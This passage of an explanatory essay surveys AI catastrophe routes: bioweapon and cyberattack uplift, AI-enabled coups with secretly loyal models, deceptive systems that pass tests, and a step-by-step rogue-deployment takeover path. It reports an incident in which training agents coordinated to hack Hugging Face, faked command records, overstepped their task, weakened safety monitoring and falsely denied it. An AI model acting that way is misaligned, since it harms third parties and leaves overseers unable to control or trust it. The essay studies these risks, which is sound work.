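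This argument is persuasive about basic skills. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet-only group grew cells successfully, far more than the researchers had expected. But the large number of graduates also weakens Jia and colleagues' case. If well over 100,000 Americans acquire these skills every year and catastrophic attacks still don't happen, something else must be preventing them. Perhaps almost nobody wants to carry one out, in which case wider access is as dangerous as the arithmetic suggests. Or attacks may also require the rarer kinds of expertise, and the danger then depends on how quickly AI becomes able to supply them.

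An attacker would also need physical materials, which a chatbot can't supply. Companies that make DNA to order can screen out dangerous requests. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design ways around such screening and found that it did not reliably succeed, although the company doubts that its test reflects what would work in reality. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), controls on information and materials may stop a lone attacker.

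These obstacles can be useful without being perfect. In the illustration, cutting the success rate from one in ten to one in a hundred would cancel out a tenfold increase in capable people. The objection is therefore a good reason to believe that the danger is smaller than AI test scores suggest, but not to ignore it. Better models will weaken the skill barrier without anyone deciding to remove it, and screening and controls on materials will protect people only as long as somebody maintains them.

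The known cases so far don't involve beginners. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Such research can often have a peaceful purpose, so this isn't evidence that any of the scientists was building a weapon. But the cases suggest that watching only for crude questions from people with little expertise would miss some of the users who matter most.

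### From espionage to extortion

Computer attacks don't require a laboratory, and an AI agent can do the practical work itself. The difficulty of acting on advice, which protects people from amateur biologists, is therefore much smaller for computer attacks.

The Chinese espionage campaign against about thirty targets was an early sign of this. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The attackers broke into only a small number of their targets. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check its findings.

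Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the same way of working among every kind of attacker the company investigated. The report covers cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims, which would have taken a team of skilled people a year earlier. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

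In one case, a Russian-speaking group whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was especially interested in military drones. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but when security products recognised this group's malicious software, AI agents automatically rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it.

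In another case, criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In one attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If true, this would have been a step from stealing information towards causing physical damage, but extortionists' claims aren't very reliable.

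Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI systems to do the work, and no longer for their technical skill.

These reports are good evidence that criminals and spies use AI for serious attacks, but weaker evidence of how much it helps them. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, sees only what people do with its own models, and can't observe what the same attackers would have achieved without them. All the cyber cases involved Claude models below Anthropic's most capable class, and none came close to a catastrophe. Criminals who want a ransom need victims who can still pay, so they have some reason to limit the damage.

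### What happened on the British test networks?

Controlled tests give a better idea of what the strongest models can do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks called ranges and lets models attack them. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all of them, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

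By December, AI models had also solved the institute's hardest range. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, compromised it without human help in every completed run, and did original security research to do so. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

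Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- **The models' safeguards were off.** An ordinary customer would first have to get around them, although a thief with a copy of the model might not.
- **The network had no active defenders.** Nobody was there to notice the intrusion and shut it down. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its ranges also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.
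- **The models started with more access than the institute intended,** because of a mistake in the setup.

The result is strong evidence that these models can plan and complete a long attack on a hardened network. It doesn't measure how often they would succeed against a bank whose security team is actively defending its network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes a little closer to real conditions, because part of its test uses real software and hardware. In that part, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite".

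OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The British institute thinks its result supports the rating for both models.

The low cost matters as much as the success rate. If real networks were no harder to attack than the simulated one, attacking a thousand of them at $168 each would cost about $168,000 in computing. An attacker with that budget could do to a country's hospitals what the gang in the earlier example did to one. But a hospital could also pay $168 to have the same model look for its weaknesses first. Whether cheap attacks lead to a catastrophe depends a good deal on whether attackers or hospitals use the models first, and on how quickly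 an understaffed hospital can fix the weaknesses it finds.

### States with weapons programmes

A state needs much less help than a lone attacker. It can hire trained scientists, buy equipment openly and give them years to fail and try again. Anthropic cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably still maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme may still need more time and a few people with very rare knowledge.

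AI may already be able to help people develop weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, didn't cross the higher threshold for new weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an earlier trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable.

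This changes which uplift studies are relevant. Most recruit novices, because a lone killer is easy to picture and there are so many potential ones. Expert users catch the AI's mistakes, already have the practical skills, and may need only one missing piece of knowledge. A finding that AI gives novices no uplift is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't help governments, which can employ experts.

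The many-actors calculation also doesn't suit states, because there are only about 200 and their decisions are not independent. One country's weapons programme gives its rival a reason to start another. States are also difficult to block, and the policy analysis that ScholarPeer describes concludes that governments mostly have to be deterred instead. Deterrence has worked reasonably well against nuclear attack, but it requires knowing who was responsible, and it can be hard to tell who released a new disease. A state also has a strong reason not to release something contagious, because it would infect its own people. That reason is weaker if its scientists believe, perhaps on an AI's overconfident advice, that they have a vaccine.

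### Coups without soldiers

A person who already holds power could cause a catastrophe without killing many people. Using AI to set up a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe by Grey and Segerie's definition.

Coups today need many people to cooperate. The leader needs soldiers to seize the parliament building, and officials, police and engineers to keep the country running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, warn the other side or stay at home. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet Union sent troops into Moscow, but elite forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

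Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a would-be dictator no longer has to persuade people to join him. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

The most straightforward way is for a head of government to replace military and civilian staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money or keep soldiers out of danger, and armies want equipment that follows orders. The danger becomes apparent only when he gives an illegal order and the systems obey.

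In the next scenario, someone senior at an AI company secretly trains its models to be loyal to him while appearing to serve their customers. Military robots built on those models could pass every security test and then take part in a coup once an army had deployed them. Since AI also helps to build new AI, one generation of models could pass the hidden loyalty on to the next. This is the kind of backdoor Ngo discusses, but an insider plants it, so the company's ordinary defences against outsiders wouldn't catch him.

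The remaining route is for a few people in a company or government to have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that never resigns or talks to journalists. They could use it to gain influence gradually until they were strong enough to take over, perhaps long before robot soldiers existed.

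Very few people are in a position to use AI to seize power, but ambition is common among those who reach the top of governments and large companies, so the share who intend to try could be far above one in a million. They could also be much more likely to succeed than a lone killer, because they start with authority, money and legitimate access to the AI.

This threat model rests more on argument than on evidence. Nobody has attempted such a coup, and no country has an army that could fight without people. Davidson and colleagues describe AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and governments would also have to trust it with weapons and essential offices. Soldiers, courts and rival agencies would have time to object during the transition, and competing AI companies might prevent anyone from getting exclusive access.

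A leader plotting a coup may not have to replace everyone with AI. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the refusal of a few elite units mattered more than the attitude of most of the army, and a plotter could begin by replacing the units that matter most. Rivals might also fail to notice that an AI system was secretly loyal to him until he used it. Obedient machines do seem to remove a check that reluctant people now provide, to the extent that they take over those people's jobs.

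A coup carried out with military AI depends on the machines obeying one person. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might then be a more reliable check than human soldiers, whom a plotter can bribe or frighten. Someone would still have to decide in advance which orders are illegal and who may change the rules. The head of government would probably want a say in both decisions, and might be the plotter.

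## How could AI cause a catastrophe that nobody ordered?

A would-be dictator can use AI to seize power only if it follows his orders. Other routes to catastrophe start with operators who have harmless goals, such as keeping a network running or getting a good test score. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems would need three things for people to lose control without anyone ordering it: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

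Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome would be so bad. Much of the disagreement is about how capable future AI will be, how it will behave and how much access people will give it. In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas.

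### A system that waits

Suppose training leaves the hospital's network agent with an aim its developer never intended, such as keeping as much access as it can. The agent works out that the developer would retrain it if this aim became visible, so it behaves perfectly in every test and then for months in the hospital. The hospital gives it more and more access because it has been so reliable. Eventually it has enough access that nobody could switch it off, and it stops cooperating.

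The agent would need to distinguish tests from real use, an ability that Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. It would also have to keep its plan out of any reasoning the developer reads, and stick to the plan for a long time. An agent that starts each job with no memory of the last would have to arrive at the same plan every time. Oversight fails here because the developer and the hospital treat good behaviour as proof of good aims.

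Some invented numbers show how little a test may reveal. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is deceptive in this way. An honest model passes the tests 99 per cent of the time. A deceptive one recognises most of the tests and passes 90 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

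The test has barely changed the developer's estimate. If deceptive models passed only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would reduce the chance of deception to about 1 per cent. Passing is therefore strong evidence against deception only if the model can't recognise the test.

Sceptics can fairly complain that an AI would appear well behaved whether or not this threat model is right. Researchers can still test the threat model by looking for clumsy attempts at this kind of deception, since models should be bad at it before they become good at it. If researchers look hard and find none, that is some reassurance, provided that the ability doesn't arrive suddenly.

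### Agents out of reach

An AI could escape its operator without a long wait. Researchers call it a "rogue deployment" when AI agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. AI companies are an obvious place for a rogue deployment to start because they have the most capable models and the computers to run them.

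Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, describes how a rogue deployment might lead to a takeover. The steps below follow *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) and a reader's summary of her argument. The other two columns are inferences from them.

| Step | What the agents must be able to do | What people fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company | Obtain computing power and conceal what they use it for | Keep track of what runs on the company's machines |
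| They compromise the systems meant to find them | Break into or mislead the monitoring | Keep the monitoring out of the agents' reach |
| They bring in newer, more capable models | Influence how the company trains those models | Check the training independently |
| The company hands them more of its work | Do the work well enough that people trust them | Keep enough staff who could do or check the work |
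| Governments and armies come to depend on the models, and the agents seize power | Turn weapons or essential services against their owners | Keep a way of managing without the models |

The agents have to succeed at every step, and people could interrupt the early ones fairly easily. A company that finds a hidden deployment can shut down the machines. But by the last row, switching the models off might also shut down the army's logistics. The agents also need much more ability to overpower a government than to set up a hidden deployment, which takes good hacking and some care.

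### Handing over control piece by piece

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI plotting against it. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people. A government that treats its people too badly risks losing workers, taxes and soldiers. If AI does the work and the fighting, the government can manage without most of its citizens and has less reason to care what they want.

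The change could come through decisions that each look sensible. The hospital lets the agent run its network, and later dismisses the network team because the agent is better and cheaper. A competing hospital replaces its managers with AI and can then charge less. Soon the health ministry needs its own AI to inspect hospitals that no person fully understands. AI companies grow rich and influence the laws on AI, while people get more of their news and opinions from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. The state might have protected people from the changes in the economy, but it would be changing in the same direction.

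This threat model requires AI that can do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, but the AI doesn't have to deceive anyone. Oversight fails because nobody is responsible for the combined effect of decisions that people supervise individually. Kulveit and colleagues, quoted by Chin and colleagues, write that people would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes."

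One objection is that people would still own the machines and have the vote. States already look after pensioners, who mostly don't work or fight, though this comparison is less comforting than it seems because pensioners have working children and workers expect to grow old themselves. A better reason for hope is that the process is slow and public, which gives people time to object. Whether objecting would help depends on competition, since a hospital that rehires its network team pays more than its rivals, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear losing a war.

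### When nobody gains control

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who has complete control of his fields but can't cook will still go hungry.

Control in this sense depends on four things, and AI could damage any of them. People have to be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system have to pursue compatible goals. If thousands of hospitals relied on the same network agent and a faulty update made every copy fail, doctors would lose patients' records, test results and drug orders all at once. They would still know what they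 wanted to achieve but would have lost the means to do it, even though the agent had gained nothing.

This kind of catastrophe mainly requires people to depend on an AI and have no backup. The AI itself needs very little ability, so Chin and colleagues think that AI far below superintelligence can already cause some loss of control.

Their definition is much broader than the usual one, which is about losing control of the AI itself. A hospital that switches off the faulty agent has regained control of the AI but may still be unable to treat anyone. The drawback of this breadth is that a severe drought would also count as a loss of control. But the definition draws attention to the fact that an off switch protects people only if they can live without the machine, which takeover scenarios tend to obscure.

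Chin and colleagues also summarise a 2024 paper by Bales that distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they need, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A rogue deployment that seizes power would dominate people, the failed update would incapacitate them, and a gradual handover would mostly disenfranchise them.

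### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI traced the July 2026 incident back to much more ordinary behaviour that began on 8 May. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach, though OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to break out to the internet through an internal server that supplied it with software, but failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same server asking whether any other agent could upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the server as a message board.

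OpenAI had opportunities to stop this. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to a test in which agents were using the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the server unusable. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its tests on 7 July, before its incident response leaders had understood how important the message board was.

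The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into software through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden data. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

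The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them coordinated much of the cheating research. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments even though this could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. But agents also got into conflicts, and during the week under investigation they never found a general way to fool the scoring system.

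Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that joined the break-in hoped to find clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. But within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would check the records of their work and fail them for getting the answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

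The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it would help the shared project. A few held back. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers pointed to one agent that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out.

The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

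### A wiki, a health portal and a false denial

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. From 26 May, some of them impersonated one of the wiki's administrators, using an account name that swapped a Latin letter for an almost identical Cyrillic one. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

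By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

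On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, 2026). Agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These two cases may be more worrying than the Medicare breach, although they affected nobody outside OpenAI. Weakening the monitoring is one of the steps towards a takeover in Cotra's account, and it makes an agent just as hard to oversee whether the agent does it by accident or on purpose. The false denial is also harder to explain as a side effect of working too hard on a task.

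We can't tell from these cases how often agents misbehave. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI also could publish only the cases it had noticed, and it had taken a week to notice a very large attack.

### Is the risk low?

In an assessment published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

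In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also thinks that severe misalignment across all situations would probably have shown up by now, and that the misalignment it does know about should cause little harm. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it. It acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, that this ability might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

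Layers like these protect best when they fail independently. A model much better at acting covertly would weaken most of them at once, since it could hide its aims from tests and its actions from monitoring.

METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

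The reason for the low risk rating matters more than the rating itself. Good safeguards can keep risk low as models become more capable, at least for a while, but risk that is low only because models lack the ability to do serious harm will rise as they improve. If METR is right, the risk from Anthropic's models was low mostly because of this lack of ability, so every more capable model requires a new assessment.

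The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that its risk was very low.

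*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants outside researchers to produce and publish much more evidence, instead of just checking companies' claims, which are often too vague to verify.

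### From a break-in to a takeover

Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is comparing it with the publicly known cheating of six months earlier, when single agents edited test files or looked up answers. By July, hundreds of agents were cooperating on projects that outlasted any one of them. She argues that another jump of that size might lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. At the end of August 2026, she expected leading agents to be able to set one up by about the end of February 2027.

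Her percentage is an intuitive estimate of the distance covered, and she presents it as one. It would be misleading if the second half of the journey were harder than the first. The July agents had shown that they could cooperate, break into a well-known company and tamper with evidence, but not that they could keep going against people trying to stop them, or that they wanted to.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the agents' aims seem to have been short-lived. They were trying to pass a test, and their reasoning about hiding evidence dealt almost entirely with fooling the automated scorer. At least 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. But these fakes were small and obvious experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,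 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A system that waits for years to take power would need an aim that lasts from one task to the next, and nobody has found such an aim in these agents.

The agents' helpfulness towards each other complicates this. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to sacrifice it for other agents. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Some also believed that they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose. Neither explanation involves a lasting aim, but both make it riskier to rely on most agents being harmless, because one agent with a dangerous aim might recruit hundreds that have none. Over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack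 on Hugging Face once it was under way.

The investigation couldn't settle these questions. OpenAI limited it to events up to 13 July, and the agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Greenblatt notes that the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after the period he and his colleagues studied.

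The way the investigators had to work is a small piece of evidence about gradual handover. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators acknowledged this weakness, but they had no other way to finish in the time available.

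Another objection is that ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so it isn't surprising that the agents hacked. OpenAI also says that the safeguards it had turned off would have detected the attack. These are good reasons not to expect the hospital's agent to attack Hugging Face soon. They are less reassuring about agents in general, because the agent that first tried to break out in May was filling in a spreadsheet. Companies also have to test what their models can do without safeguards, so the most capable models will run with the fewest restrictions again.

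Moody objects to calling any of this "rogue" because he thinks it misleadingly treats software as a person. A reader of Cotra's essay similarly suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That may well be true, but it could also be said of Omohundro's chess robot. Even a short-lived aim can lead to lasting damage if an agent takes a destructive enough step to achieve it. The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought the clues were there. If they had thought the clues were in a power station's control system, nothing in their recorded motives suggests that all of them would have stayed out of it.

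A criminal planning this attack would have had to give the agents a motive, get them to use their hacking skills, remove their safeguards and keep the agents from being noticed. At OpenAI, each of these things happened for an innocent reason. The agents' motive was to pass an impossible test. The testers asked for hacking because they wanted to measure it, and they removed the safeguards to get an accurate result. They then failed to notice what the agents were doing. The agents also had a reason to hide their cheating, because under the instructions they had to use one particular flaw and would fail if they used anything else.

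## Does an AI that obeys its operator make misuse more dangerous?

A more obedient AI would not have attacked Hugging Face, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. But a coup carried out with military AI would depend on the AI's obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this tension the alignment dilemma. They apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), future AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

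Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on an argument that the philosopher Simon Friederich published in 2023. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself, because power is useful for many goals. Friederich argued that a fully aligned AGI, by definition, does what its operators want, so it gives them the same power. It is hard to accept the first claim and reject the second, because a machine that could overpower humanity for its own ends could also do so for someone else's. They doubt that any human could be trusted with that much power. If many people had such a machine, any one of them might try to subjugate the rest.

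### Why the dilemma isn't true by definition

Friederich's argument assumes that the AI is aligned with its operators. But an AI can be aligned with any person or group, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. An AI whose target is one general gives no weight to what anyone else wants. If the target instead includes everyone whose interests matter morally, alignment no longer implies a risk of misuse.

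This defends the concept of alignment but gives developers little practical guidance. The hospital's patients, its network team and an extortion gang all want different things from the network agent. An agent aligned with all of them would need a rule for settling their disagreements, and would have to disobey whoever lost. An AI aligned with everyone therefore can't simply obey its operator.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough for anyone to run a dictatorship with it. Another might follow orders well enough for someone to use it in a single catastrophic attack, yet still be liable to take over.

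Finally, people change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match its target's current goals, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as the target's goals change. Suppose a dictator trains robots to share his wish to conquer a neighbouring country, and six months later he wants a ceasefire. The robots would stop fighting if they were dynamically aligned, but carry on if they were only statically aligned.

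Static alignment therefore makes long, complicated misuse harder, because the plan will probably change along the way. But a statically aligned AI also becomes misaligned as soon as its target wants something new. Dynamic alignment avoids this problem, whether the target is a dictator or a hospital. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces. Teaching a model to follow any instruction seems to favour dynamic alignment, whereas training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to favour static alignment.

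The risk of misuse also depends on how a dynamically aligned AI identifies whom to follow. If the network agent follows whoever has the administrator password, it will follow a gang that steals the password.

### Who can turn alignment techniques to bad ends?

Alignment doesn't have to increase the risk of misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it probably does in practice, because the main alignment techniques are general. A method that can make a model more honest can usually also make it more dishonest. How much this adds to the danger depends on who has enough access to use the method.

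| Method | How it works | Access needed to misuse it | Who has that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | A user words a request to get past the model's safeguards. | Sending the model messages | Any user |
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI compare the model's answers, and training strengthens the preferred kind. | Training the model further | Its designers, and customers if the company lets them retrain it |
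| Representation engineering | Someone inserts patterns into the model's internal activity, such as those that go with honesty or power-seeking. | The model's internal activity | Its designers, thieves who have copied it, and anyone if the model is open-weight |

Jailbreaking takes advantage of an alignment technique in which developers use feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model a better source of dangerous information, and only harmlessness works against that. A model without any of this training might produce a recipe for a poison, but getting a usable one from it would be much harder.

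The researchers who developed constitutional AI, a way of training one model with feedback from another, warned in 2022 that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung).

Companies would want most of these techniques even if nobody worried about safety, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. Safety researchers are therefore less to blame for the tradeoff than it might seem. Much of the tradeoff exists because AI that is useful to customers is also useful to people who want to cause harm. This doesn't reduce the danger, but it means safety researchers couldn't remove it by stopping their work.

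### Can't developers train AI to refuse?

The natural reply is that developers can train a model to follow reasonable orders and refuse harmful ones. Most developers try to do this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that GPT-4 resisted giving answers considered harmful even when its designers asked for them.

Refusal doesn't completely escape the dilemma, because an agent that refuses a gang's order is still following its developer. The refusal protects the hospital from the gang, but it doesn't protect anybody from the developer, who can train another version without refusals. Developers already do this for testing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer every request and used for internal evaluations. Someone inside an AI company may therefore have access to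 a far more obedient model than any customer.

Refusals do not reliably stop users. Being helpful and being harmless can conflict, and many jailbreaks exploit that conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that no company had managed to prevent misuse of its models, and that agents were especially vulnerable because there are more ways to attack them.

They are more hopeful about very capable AI. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to trick it. They worry about an AGI that developers have only partly aligned, which can reliably carry out a human plan but doesn't reliably refuse a terrible one. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit refusals, since few people want an assistant that resists their requests.

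Even a developer with good intentions has to decide whose orders come first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation deploying an agent, the operator and the end user as parties who may all have a claim on the agent's behaviour. Ranking them is partly a political choice that better engineering won't settle.

Refusal training protects least when the model is open-weight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that a small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusals, even with cheap methods and sometimes even with harmless data. Anyone with modest technical skill can do this, and the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. But open-weight models also let independent researchers study safety, and they make it harder for a few companies to monopolise powerful AI. Releasing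 a model's weights may therefore increase the danger from lone attackers while reducing the danger of a coup.

### An AI that accepts correction

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. Shah and colleagues include a broader sense, in which the AI also helps keep its developers or users informed and in control. A corrigible network agent would not lock out the hospital's team.

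Corrigibility appeals to safety researchers partly because designers don't have to write down all of human morality. They only need the system to stay open to correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls it an "amoral" target for this reason. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making it the AI's only goal, but concedes that this would require careful governance to prevent misuse.

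Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if people can correct an AI's goals, they can also replace them with terrible ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* tries to distinguish a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. According to the paper, how to build a corrigible agent that still resists misuse is an unsolved problem.

Part of the problem looks solvable, because an AI can accept orders to stop without accepting every order to act. The network agent could refuse to encrypt the hospital's files and still let anyone with the right authority switch it off. Shutting down a hospital's network can do harm too, but an AI that does nothing is usually much less dangerous than one that carries out any order.

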